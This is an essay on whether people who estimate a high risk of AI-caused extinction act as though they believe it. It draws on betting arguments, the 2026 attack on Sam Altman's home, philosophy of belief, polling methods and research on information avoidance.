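In *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen challenges people who worry about AI catastrophe to buy put options. A put is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a fixed date, so it gains value when the asset's price falls. Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on cheap puts that pay only in a crash, while keeping the rest of one's savings invested as usual. He argues that many of the bad scenarios include a catastrophe well before everyone dies, which leaves time to collect.

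Few worriers buy the puts. Cowen suggests that this may be because their intuitions "realize" that AI "really won't be that bad after all". By writing "realize" rather than "suspect", he goes from doubting their sincerity to implying that AI is fairly safe, since people can only realize what is true. (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made a related argument about investors as a whole, based on low interest rates.)

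The writer Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, replies that AI will most likely boost the economy enormously, so betting against the market would be a terrible idea, and that the bet would be pointless if AI kills everyone. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, adds that the investment advice he has heard from safety advocates is mostly bullish, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. These advocates expect AI to become extremely powerful and think this has some chance of causing extinction, but the first belief matters more to an investor.

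Cowen doesn't accept long positions as evidence, because ordinary shares earn normal returns even if their owner is wrong about AI. That is a fair point about index funds, but some of the advocates Yglesias knows recommend options that expire worthless unless the market rises steeply, so buyers lose money if AI disappoints. Buying these options is good evidence that someone expects powerful AI, but not that they fear it, since an optimist would make the same bet. Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" for the safety view that it isn't easier to tell apart from optimism.

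Whether a believer should buy puts depends mainly on how likely a market crash is to come before extinction, with enough time left to spend the winnings. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 1% a year and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that such a crash would come before it. That raises the yearly chance of a payout by 0.2 percentage points. If the puts return 50 times their price in a crash, each dollar of puts is worth 10 cents more (50 × 0.002) to this person than to someone with no fear of AI. Buyers of crash insurance usually lose more than 10 cents per dollar on average, because sellers charge for taking on the risk, so this believer can reasonably decline.

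Someone who sees a 5% chance each year of an AI disaster that crashes the market before it strikes has much less excuse for not buying puts, because at the same prices that belief adds $2.50 to the value of each dollar spent on them. Cowen's challenge therefore works against people who confidently expect a slow disaster, but not against those who fear a sudden one or think any disaster unlikely. Chivers's reply is also limited, because it doesn't justify failing to write to one's representative.

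### A bet paid in advance

People can bet on the end of the world if the optimist pays first, since the pessimist could not collect after winning. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. As Caplan explains in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he gave Yudkowsky $100 at the start, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" on that date.

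If Yudkowsky is right, he has an extra $100 to spend before the world ends. Otherwise, he has in effect borrowed the money at about 5.5% a year after inflation, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years. Caplan therefore sees the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

Nobody else took the same bet until 2026. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports that Greg Colburn accepted $250 and agreed to repay $500, again adjusted for inflation and due on the same date. Because that date is less than four years away, Colburn is borrowing at about 19% a year or more. Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, which he thinks they obviously would do if they took their own view seriously.

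That is only true of people who think doom is very likely. Ignoring impatience, someone who takes $100 to spend now and promises to repay $200 later gains only if the chance of never having to repay is above 50%. A person who puts it at 10% would expect to repay $180 (0.9 × 200) for every $100 received. The median AI researcher gives 5% over a much longer period, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has said only "more than 10%" within a decade. Turning Caplan down would be consistent with their stated beliefs.

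Accepting the bet doesn't prove much either. Any ordinary loan is also a bet on extinction, because nobody would be left to repay it. In 2017 a homeowner could have borrowed at a lower rate than Yudkowsky got from Caplan, so he evidently wasn't looking for the best deal. One of his conditions was that Caplan's announcement say Yudkowsky was trying to use Caplan's perfect betting record to keep the world from ending.

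The bets do show that "I could never collect" is a poor excuse for someone nearly certain of doom by 2030. Such a person could borrow heavily and, if they didn't want to spend the money on themselves, give it to a group trying to prevent the catastrophe.

### "Then why are you racing to build it?"

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), "you don't act like you believe it" is the obvious response when an AI company warns that its technology could become vastly more powerful. Company employees usually answer that a competitor would build it anyway.

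Yudkowsky and Soares, who think superhuman AI would kill everyone, also doubt that AI executives mean what they say. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance of a civilization-scale disaster at 10 to 25%. Bridge engineers, by comparison, generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that some executives show what Caplan calls a "missing mood", because they talk about the end of the world without the grief or horror that normally comes with believing in it.

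But Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the executives are, if anything, underestimating the danger. They and the skeptics both infer from the same behavior that the executives don't fully believe their own warnings, yet the two groups disagree completely about the risk. We therefore can't tell from the behavior alone how dangerous AI is.

Some people join AI companies because they are worried. Carlsmith explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he left a research job at a large charitable funder in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's AI, Claude. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits, says Anthropic might play an important role in that, and thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He went because he thinks AI companies are well placed to do some useful work, such as safety research on the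 newest models, and that he can do more good inside than outside. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else may build it anyway.

This justification is easy to abuse, as Carlsmith acknowledges. Elon Musk, who once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in 2025 that it was happening with or without him and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. Any AI company could say the same however dangerous AI became, so the argument would excuse building almost anything unless it specified when the company would stop.

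Carlsmith does set some limits. He says that if the job keeps him from writing publicly as he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave, and he plans to arrange his finances so he can afford to quit. He also thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race on its own. One commenter asked what conditions would make that a good idea, and Carlsmith's defense is much stronger if that question has a clear answer in advance. Another commenter thought he was "tying himself in knots" to justify a decision he knew was wrong, though most readers who voted on that comment disagreed.

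Others may stay from weakness of will, acting against their own judgment of what is best, like a smoker who wants to quit but lights another cigarette. A high salary could tempt them to do this. But weakness of will can be used to excuse any inaction, so it is a more convincing defense when there are signs of a struggle. Smokers who want to quit throw away their cigarettes, start again and admit that they are failing. An engineer who has called their own work reckless for years but has never looked into another job shows no such signs.

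### The charge that warnings are marketing

Some critics go further and suggest a motive for issuing warnings one doesn't believe. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI. On this view, warning that a technology could destabilize civilization makes it sound worth owning, and makes a company that seems unusually responsible sound like the right owner. AI executives accuse each other of this too. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that OpenAI's chief executive made the accusation about an Anthropic model in April 2026. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* notes that Altman had himself signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction.

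A commercial motive is a good reason to discount executives' warnings, because someone who didn't believe in the danger might give the same ones. But frightening the public also hurts AI companies. Axios describes them as "in full panic" about public dislike of AI, and afraid that both parties will rush to slow or stop it. Altman was warning about the end of the world in 2015, before OpenAI had anything to sell, but that doesn't rule out a commercial motive. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that such talk already helped executives raise money from funders who sincerely feared AI.

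People who give something up to issue a warning are harder to accuse of marketing. Fortune (2026) lists several who resigned, including Hinton, who put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares in September, shortly before the company was due to go public, and Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, takes this as a sign that he meant what he said.

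The Daily Wire still suspected a stunt. It noted that Coxon might own shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and argued that Anthropic wanted regulation that would shut out its competitors. But it also said that people should take the concerns seriously whatever the motives for raising them, which reasonably separates the speaker's sincerity from the size of the risk. Forlini objects to the warning itself, because Coxon offered no documents or specific examples of what the companies had done wrong. That lack of evidence would weaken Coxon's case even if everyone agreed that he was sincere.

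The New Republic also argues that Amodei's proposals, such as transparency laws and progressive taxes, are too modest for someone who thinks AI could destabilize civilization within a year or two. But the same article says that no company could stop if it wanted to, because its employees would leave, its investors would sue and China would carry on. If so, Amodei may have proposed only what seemed achievable. Those obstacles are a better excuse for not stopping alone than for not asking governments to make every company stop, since asking is easy. In July Amodei did sign the statement calling for tools to "pace the frontier", but that falls well short of a demand to stop.

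### The claim that true believers would turn to violence

In the ugliest version of the argument, anyone who really expected AI to kill everyone would attack the people building it. *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026) collects examples from social media. Trey Goff mocked people who say that AI will kill everyone's children but condemn violence to prevent it, and told them to "have the courage of your convictions" or shut up. João Camargo wrote that nobody believes them, because killing AI leaders would clearly be justified if those leaders were likely to cause human extinction.

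On 10 April 2026 a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that, according to the criminal complaint, he then drove to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that he allegedly wrote of having to "show that I am fully sincere in my message". If he did, he had accepted the critics' premise that believers prove their sincerity through violence.

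A few days earlier, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councilor who supported a data center project. The shooter left a note reading "no data centers", which gives no sign of a fear of extinction.

Safety advocates immediately condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home. The head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" (*FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home*, 2026). Two protest groups, Pause AI and Stop AI, also condemned it and said the suspect had never been a member (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). The suspect had posted 34 messages on Pause AI's public chat server over about two years. The group said that none explicitly called for violence, and argued that frightened people need peaceful ways to act so that they don't become isolated and desperate (PauseAI, *Statement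 on the attack on Sam Altman's residence*, 2026).

The simplest reply to Goff and Camargo is that violence is wrong. A person can fear extinction and still refuse to attack anyone, just as a parent desperate to save a dying child can refuse to rob a bank for the money. This reply doesn't excuse general inaction, because a believer who rejects violence can still act lawfully.

The other reply is that violence would fail. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) argues that companies would replace any executive or researcher they lost, and that if one company closed, others would buy its chips. Yudkowsky thinks only an international ban would work, and that violence makes a ban less likely by driving away the public and politicians. He compares AI with nuclear weapons, where people who feared nuclear war in the 1940s worked to build an international system that slowed the spread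 of the weapons, rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove their fear.

Yudkowsky argues that removing any single person or company would not stop AI. Some commenters objected that violent movements have sometimes succeeded, and pointed to the American Revolution, but the colonists were fighting one government over one territory.

The argument that violence wouldn't work could become an excuse for doing nothing, since one resignation wouldn't stop AI either. Yudkowsky accepts that other researchers would replace any who quit. But a law needs many supporters, so small lawful efforts can add up. Someone who rejects violence because they think only a treaty would work has good reason to support the treaty.

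Goff's taunt also leaves believers no acceptable answer, because defending violence would make them dangerous and condemning it supposedly makes them insincere. Nearly everyone condemns violence, whether or not they fear AI, so condemning it isn't evidence of what a person believes about AI.

### How much should inaction change our minds?

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a speaker sincerely believes AI may kill everyone. Suppose also that 80% of sincere believers would make no change to their work or plans, because they see little they could achieve, and that 98% of non-believers would make no change either. Out of 100 believers and 100 non-believers, 80 and 98 would then change nothing, so the chance that a speaker who changes nothing is sincere is 80/(80 + 98), or about 45%, only five points lower than the listener's initial estimate.

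Seeing someone act would change the estimate much more. Only 20 of the believers and 2 of the non-believers would act, so the chance that someone who acts is sincere is 20/22, or 91%. This makes a resignation that involves sacrifice stronger evidence of sincerity than an ordinary career is of insincerity.

The result is very different when acting is easy and clearly effective. If a referendum would obviously reduce the risk and supporting it required no sacrifice, perhaps only 10% of believers would fail to support it, compared with 70% of non-believers.

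| What the listener watches for | Believers who don't do it | Non-believers who don't do it | Chance of sincerity if the speaker doesn't do it | Chance of sincerity if the speaker does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing work or plans | 80% | 98% | 45% | 91% |
| Supporting a cheap, clearly effective measure | 10% | 70% | 12.5% | 75% |

These percentages are invented, and the speaker's critics and defenders could disagree about them. The strength of the objection depends on how much more often non-believers stay passive than believers do.

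Repeated failures to act are rarely independent evidence. Someone who thinks nothing they do will help has one reason for ten failures, so the tenth adds almost nothing to the first. If the ten were independent, and each as informative as the one in the first row, they would lower the listener's confidence to about 12%.

Ordinary people can do few things that would clearly reduce AI risk without much sacrifice. An AI executive has more options. If an executive claims to fear extinction but opposes a workable safety law that would bind every competitor equally, and has no good objection to its details, that is a strong reason to doubt the claim.

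None of this changes the estimate of the danger very much. Suppose a listener would put the risk at 10% if the speaker were sincere, and at 4% on other evidence alone. If the listener thinks the speaker is as likely to be sincere as not, the estimate is 7%. It falls to 6.7% if the speaker makes no change to their work or plans, and to about 4.8% if the speaker doesn't support the referendum. If the speaker confessed to making it all up, the estimate would fall to the 4% supported by the other evidence.

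A speaker's behavior should lower our estimate of the danger only if it reveals something about the danger itself. AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, as Axios notes, so their employees could have reassuring information that outsiders lack. If a ship's engineer says the ship is sinking but doesn't go near the lifeboats, passengers may reasonably suspect that it isn't. But an AI researcher who expects human extinction has no similar way to escape, so staying at work is much weaker evidence that the danger isn't real.

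## Can people state a risk without believing it?

Imagine a voter, Maria, who tells a pollster that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. She means it and would tell a friend the same thing. That evening she works out that she will pay off her mortgage in 2044, without thinking about AI. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether someone like Maria believes what she told the pollster, and their answers lead to different predictions about what she will do next.

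### Beliefs taken on trust

We use many beliefs without noticing them, as when the doorbell rings and we conclude that someone is at the door. Sperber (1997), in *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs*, calls such beliefs intuitive and compares the mind's store of them to a database whose contents we freely use as premises. A reflective belief is embedded in another belief that gives a reason to accept it. Sperber's example is a girl called Lisa, whose science teacher says that there are millions of suns. Lisa thought "the Sun" named a single object, so she isn't sure what the teacher means. She trusts the teacher, so she will repeat the sentence and agree when other people say it, but she can't conclude much from it.

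Maria may hold her 10% in the same way, as "people who understand AI say there is a 10% chance". If so, she would revise her number if those people revised theirs, but she would struggle to explain how AI might kill anyone, and she would not use the number when working out her mortgage. Many AI experts may be in a similar position. Most experts in Field's survey agreed that catastrophic risks deserve concern, though few had heard of instrumental convergence.

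Reflective beliefs can be very firm. Sperber points out that years before anyone proved Fermat's last theorem, mathematicians were surer of it than of most everyday facts. Reflective ideas can also become intuitive with practice. Children first have to work out whether a number is odd, and later they just see it. If the same is true of AI risk, people who work on it every day should apply the belief to their own plans more readily than people who give the same probability of catastrophe but seldom think about it.

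The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier applied Sperber's distinction to rumors in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). In 2016 a rumor spread that senior Democrats were abusing children in a Washington pizzeria. Many Americans said they believed it, but only one man went in with a rifle to free them. Others left one-star reviews. Mercier concludes that most people who accept such rumors believe them reflectively, because anyone who intuitively believed children were imprisoned there would have done far more.

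### A different attitude, or just a vague idea?

Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, argues that "belief" covers two different attitudes. One is factual belief, which guides what we do in every setting where it is relevant. Children who pretend that a lump of Playdough is a cookie are startled when an adult really bites it, because they knew all along that it was Playdough. Factual beliefs also supply background assumptions for our other thoughts. People who imagine Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat imagine it sinking, because they believe marble sinks. People also tend to drop factual beliefs when the evidence goes against them.

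Religious credence, as Van Leeuwen calls it, lacks these features. The Vezo of Madagascar treat their ancestors as present when they build tombs or interpret dreams, but in other settings they treat death as the end. In a study of people who left cults, the final stage of doubt was set off in 71% of cases by a clash of values, such as finding out that the guru had behaved immorally. Van Leeuwen suspects that people hold many ideological claims this way too, including claims about facts, such as the claim that global warming does not exist.

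If Maria's 10% is a credence of this kind, it should matter to her at a meeting about AI risk but not at the bank. She might see it as part of who she is. Reassuring test results would hardly change her number, but a scandal involving a leader she admired might.

Levy (2017), another philosopher, replies that people often fail to apply ordinary factual beliefs when the facts are hard to picture. Even people who studied evolution at college often reason about nature in ways that contradict the theory, without rejecting it. *Believing in Shmeliefs* (Levy, 2024) compares beliefs to maps. A pirate's treasure map marked "30 paces from the big palm tree" is hard to follow, but it is still a map. "AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone" is at least as sketchy, since it doesn't specify how the disaster would happen or what to do about it.

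Levy would therefore expect Maria to act once someone made the consequences plain. People can act on beliefs they take from experts. A patient who believes a lump is dangerous on a doctor's word alone will probably have it removed within weeks, because the doctor also says what to do about it. The pizzeria rumor also had obvious implications, so failing to act on it was stronger evidence of disbelief than failing to act on AI risk is.

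Van Leeuwen rejects Levy's explanation in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*. But according to a review of his later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, he offers no systematic evidence of how many religious people hold their doctrines in this half-serious way. Levy accepts that some people mistake imaginings for beliefs. He thinks some followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory began by playing at solving puzzles and forgot it was a game. A few people who trade predictions of doom online may have done the same. For most survey respondents, who have hardly thought about extinction from AI, the simpler explanation is that they have only a vague idea of it.

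### When judgment and habit disagree

In 2008 the philosopher Tamar Gendler coined the word "alief" for an automatic reaction that can conflict with what a person believes. Visitors on a glass walkway above the Grand Canyon believe it will hold them but tremble anyway. Maria would have the opposite reaction. She judges that the world is in danger but feels calm because her street looks the same as ever.

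On Gendler's account, Maria's belief should still guide her when she stops to think. Alief can therefore explain why people who expect a catastrophe sleep well. It explains their pension and voting decisions less well, because people usually do think about those.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, doubts that we can neatly separate judgment from habit. Habits often respond to evidence, as when someone parks in a new place and soon walks there without thinking, while considered opinions can be very stubborn. In his view, believing something means having a cluster of tendencies to say, feel, infer and do certain things, and a person can have some without the rest.

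One of Schwitzgebel's examples is Ben, who reads in an email that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. On each of the next two days, he drives toward the bridge before remembering. He also asks his spouse to collect the dry cleaning, forgetting that his new route goes past the shop. Another example is Juliet, a white professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but is more surprised when a black student says something clever than when a white student does. Schwitzgebel thinks it is wrong to say flatly either that they believe these things or that they don't. He compares them to a computer that is nearly always stable but tends to crash after printing. Whether we should call it stable depends on what we want to use it for.

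Maria would be another such case. A campaigner predicting which side she would take in an argument can say she believes in the risk, and an economist predicting her savings can say she doesn't. If Schwitzgebel is right, there is no exact percentage of the public that "really" believes in extinction from AI, and pollsters would learn more by finding out which tendencies go with saying one believes in it. His account describes Maria well, but it doesn't predict which tendencies she will lack, so almost any behavior would be consistent with it.

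### Believing that one ought to believe

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "belief in belief" in *Breaking the Spell* (2006) for the view that believing in God is good, which people can hold whether or not they believe in God. Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea more widely in a 2007 essay, borrowing a story from the astronomer Carl Sagan. A man says there is a dragon in his garage. When a visitor asks to see it, he says it is invisible. When the visitor offers to throw flour in the air to reveal its outline, he says flour passes through it. Yudkowsky argues that because the man knows in advance which results he will have to explain away, some part of him must expect an empty garage.

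Maria might similarly think that responsible people worry about AI and count herself as one of them. She would then defend the 10% but avoid any prediction that could embarrass her, and have an excuse ready for each year in which nothing happened. This may be true of some people in circles where giving a high probability of doom earns respect. It seems less likely for the general public, since most people gain little respect from their neighbors by fearing extinction from AI. Rethink Priorities suspected that some were embarrassed to mention it.

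### Answers that show which side someone is on

All these accounts assume that Maria is trying to tell the truth. Some respondents may instead give an expressive answer, calling extinction likely because they dislike technology companies or the government. Political scientists have tested for this by giving people a reason to be accurate.

In *You Cannot be Serious* (2015), Prior, Sood and Khanna studied why supporters of the president's party describe the economy more favorably than opponents do. They ran two experiments on national samples of Americans, with 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each person answered five factual questions on subjects such as unemployment and the federal debt. In 2004, a randomly chosen group earned $1 per correct answer. In 2008, a third of the sample earned $2 per correct answer, and another third instead read a message asking them to be as accurate as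 they could.

Both the money and the message significantly narrowed the gap between the parties. Prior and colleagues suggest that some people may have known the less flattering answer but withheld it until they had a reason to be accurate, while others may not have known and guessed in their party's favor unless something made them think harder.

In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) paid some people for correct answers, and the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers shrank by more than half. When they also paid a smaller amount for "don't know", the gap shrank by about four-fifths. Many partisans apparently did not know the answer and had guessed in their party's favor.

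Levy objects that people paid for correct answers may give the answer they think the researcher considers correct, whatever they believe. He finds an experiment by Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks more convincing. Just after Donald Trump's first inauguration, they showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds there and at Barack Obama's, and asked which showed more people. 15% of Trump voters chose the photograph of Trump's crowd, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. Obama's crowd was plainly bigger, so most of that 15% must have been showing support for Trump rather than reporting what they saw.

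In *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?* (2018), the political scientist Adam Berinsky found a different result for rumors. He asked Republicans whether Obama was a Muslim and Democrats whether people in the federal government had known in advance about the attacks of 11 September 2001. He tried several ways to discourage expressive answers, but none made much difference, and he concluded that very few people were giving them.

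Extinction from AI is more like Berinsky's rumors than like the unemployment rate, because respondents have no known answer to hide. But an answer can be sincere and still have no belief behind it. Levy suggests that someone who has never heard that Clinton gave uranium to Russia may simply ask themselves whether it sounds like something she would do. A voter who distrusts AI companies could decide in the same way whether their products might end humanity, and forget the question by dinner. (These are the non-attitudes that Converse described.)

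Expressive answers also don't explain The Argument's poll well. Someone who calls extinction likely just to attack AI could make the same point just as easily by naming AI as a top issue. Yet voters who thought extinction likely named AI only slightly more often than everyone else did, as far as the rounded figures show. Expressive answers could more easily explain part of the recent gap between liberals and conservatives in concern about AI ending humanity. To test this, a pollster could ask a random half of the sample to answer accurately. If the gap were narrower in that half, partisan feeling would probably explain some of it.

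### Why paying for accuracy fails

Researchers can't simply pay people for accurate estimates of extinction, and waiting decades for the result is only part of the reason. Suppose a survey pays $100 × (1 − error²), where the error is the distance between the probability a person states and what happens, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. For an ordinary event, this rule rewards honesty. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% and states a probability p expects

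100 × [0.1 × (1 − (1 − p)²) + 0.9 × (1 − p²)]

dollars. That is highest when p is 0.1, at $91. Answering zero would bring $90.

If the event is human extinction, nobody can collect the payment when it happens, so the term multiplied by 0.1 drops out, leaving 100 × 0.9 × (1 − p²). An honest answer of 10% is now worth $89.10, and an answer of zero is worth $90. Zero is the best answer for everyone who thinks there is any chance of survival, however frightened they are, so the payment would produce reassuring numbers that don't measure belief.

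The organizers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided this by paying people to predict each other's answers, but someone can predict an answer well without agreeing with it. Paying in advance, as Caplan did, works only with people willing to go into debt over the question. Asking people to be accurate is more practical, since it narrowed the partisan gaps without any payment. Prior and colleagues' wording would need to change, because it told people that answers were right or wrong and that they would see their score.

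### Does the number affect other beliefs?

A pollster can test whether Maria reasons from her 10% estimate without knowing whether the estimate is right. If she gives humanity a 10% chance of dying out within ten years, she can't consistently give more than a 90% chance that the United States will hold a presidential election in 2040. The pollster can also ask how likely she is to live another ten years. If she is 35 and would otherwise have a 98% chance, her answer should be about 88% (0.98 × 0.9).

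Before mentioning AI, the pollster should ask the respondent how likely she is to survive, among questions on health or retirement. Suppose she says 98%, and later gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone. That would show she hadn't applied the belief to her own survival, which both Sperber and Levy would expect of an idea she finds hard to reason with. The pollster could show her the two answers together and let her change either. If she lowers her chance of survival to 88%, she is treating the 10% as a fact about her own life. If she cuts the 10% to almost nothing, she probably never held it firmly.

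### Does it respond to evidence?

The event at Harvard is a small test of this. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes. One of his objections was that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience could also ask questions. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, about 180 people came, and 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

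Their median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This exaggerates the change, because people chose among seven broad ranges. The mean rose only from about 50% to 57%. Of the 89 people, 54 kept the same answer, 29 went up and 6 went down. Newcomers' estimates changed the most.

| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
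|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers' estimates did not rise faster just because they began lower. We would expect this pattern if people were weighing the arguments, since those who already knew them heard little new. But newcomers may also be easier for a confident speaker to sway, and people who have just spent an hour at a talk like this may feel they ought to sound worried. The expert group's drop comes from only two people. Soares also co-wrote the study, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted.

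A better test would include reassuring evidence, because someone whose estimate only rises isn't responding to evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, the worried participants' median estimate of the risk fell somewhat after long discussions with skeptics. The change was away from the view of their own side, so social pressure from like-minded people is an unlikely explanation.

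### Does it predict cheap acts?

The Harvard survey recorded opinions but not actions. After the event, 96% of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 85% agreed strongly, up from 73%. A petition or a donation box at the exit would have shown how many would act when it took a minute or a few dollars.

Levy describes experiments in which Christians were more likely to bid in a charity auction on Sundays than on other days, and Muslims gave more to charity just after the call to prayer. Van Leeuwen takes such results as a sign that religious credence stops guiding behavior outside religious settings. Levy thinks they show only that people act on a belief when something reminds them of it. People who fear extinction from AI might likewise give money on the night of a talk about it and ignore the same request a month later, but that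 alone wouldn't show which explanation is right.

Levy doubts that people believe something when they repeatedly fail to act on it even though its implications are "salient and plain" to them. To test belief by this standard, researchers would have to remind people of the risk they stated and explain what a small act could achieve before giving them the chance to do it. If those who had said 10% then acted no more often than those who had said zero, it would be hard to maintain that the first group believed their answer, unless they thought the act was useless. The survey should ask separately whether people think the act would help.

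Signing a petition can be a way to show dislike for AI companies. A donation can better separate that dislike from belief in the risk if people can choose where the money goes. Researchers could give each participant $10 to keep or to divide between a group working to prevent extinction and a group that helps workers who lose their jobs to AI. People angry at the industry might give to either. If Maria believes her 10% estimate, she should favor the extinction group more than people who share her anger but not her estimate.

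## Are people avoiding the thought?

Maria, who gave AI a 10% chance of killing everyone and then planned her mortgage up to 2044, may believe her number and find it so frightening that she avoids thinking about it. The main alternative is that the belief has low salience, meaning it causes her little distress and seldom comes to mind because nothing in her day reminds her of it.

Most of the time we couldn't tell which is true, because in both cases Maria says nothing about AI and carries on. We should see the difference when someone raises the subject.

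| Situation | If Maria is avoiding the thought | If it just rarely comes to mind |
|---|---|---|
| A news story reminds her of the risk | She is distressed and quickly turns to something else | She thinks about it for a while, then other news crowds it out |
| Someone offers her free, useful information | She refuses, even if refusing costs her something | She accepts if it is no trouble |
| She feels powerless | She turns away more | She is less interested, but wouldn't pay to stay ignorant |

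### Paying not to know

Economists usually assume that information is worth having only if it leads to a better decision, and that a person can otherwise ignore it without harm. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews a large body of research in which people turn down information that is free and useful. The paper defines active avoidance as cases where a person knows the information exists and either has free access to it or would refuse it even if it were free. By that standard, most people who have never read about extinction from AI aren't avoiding anything. Many don't know what there is to read, and all of them have other uses for their time.

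An experiment by the economists Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff meets the standard unusually well. They recruited 194 sexually active people aged 18 to 25, drew their blood, and taught them about the two types of herpes simplex virus, according to Claremont Graduate University's *CGU study finds that college students will pay to avoid STD testing* (2014). Both types are incurable, but most participants thought type 2 was worse. Participants could then have their blood tested and receive $10, or give up the money and not find out whether they had the virus.

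Golman and colleagues report that 5% gave up the $10 to avoid the type 1 result and 16% to avoid the type 2 result. Everyone who refused the first also refused the second, so about two-thirds of those who refused the type 2 test were willing to take the type 1 test. They were avoiding one particular piece of news, not needles or medical tests in general, since they had already given blood and were willing to take the other test. In another part of the study, people were more willing to pay to learn early whether they had won a lottery when the prize was larger, although knowing early was useless to them. *Fantasy and Dread*, the published version, says that people want information more when they expect a more pleasant future.

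People can dread information even when it might turn out to be reassuring because, as Golman and colleagues point out, new information also draws attention to the subject. Suppose Maria could read a report that is equally likely to raise her estimate of the risk from 10% to 15% or to lower it to 5%. If her distress is proportional to the probability, the change in her estimate leaves it the same on average. But if the report also makes her think about AI for 20 minutes a day instead of two, her distress that week will be ten times as great on average, and five times as great even if the news is good (half the probability for ten times as long). She has to weigh that distress against whatever the report would help her to do, and if it wouldn't help her to do anything, she is better off not reading it.

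Medical studies support the idea that people are much more willing to receive information they can use. In an experiment that Golman and colleagues describe, 33–47% of people were willing to take a test for a genetic condition when there was no treatment, and 80–93% when there was one. In another, people who expected to be devastated by bad news were less keen to receive it, unless they thought they could reduce the risk.

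*One in three people avoid information about their own health* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development) describes a 2025 meta-analysis of 92 studies with 564,497 participants. Avoidance was highest for Alzheimer's disease (41%) and Huntington's disease (40%), which are incurable, and lowest for diabetes (24%), which patients can manage. Low confidence in one's ability to handle health decisions was among the strongest predictors of avoidance.

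Huntington's disease is also the closest medical parallel to Maria's mortgage. The child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a test can settle the matter, but many people at risk never take it. In a study by Emily Oster and colleagues, untested people who knew they were at risk made much the same major life decisions as people who had tested negative, and very different ones from people who had tested positive. The untested people also tended to be optimistic about their chances, so some may have persuaded themselves that the danger was smaller than it was, rather than believing in it and avoiding the thought of it.

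Even so, these rates are too low to account for most of the gap. About 93% of the voters in The Argument's poll who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two issues. If 41% of these voters were avoiding the thought, as with Alzheimer's, and all of them would otherwise have listed AI, 52 of the 93 points would still be unexplained. The 41% is a high estimate, because the meta-analysis counted people who put off an appointment or said they were likely to avoid information, as well as those who refused it outright.

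### A town that knew

In these experiments, avoidance is something people do alone, but the sociologist Kari Norgaard argues that a whole community can do it together. She spent a winter in a rural community in western Norway that she calls Bygdaby, and described it in *Living in Denial* (2011). The winter was unusually warm, and according to Penguin Random House's summary of the book, local and national newspapers explicitly linked the weather to global warming. Yet residents did not write letters to the editor, press politicians or cut down on fossil fuels.

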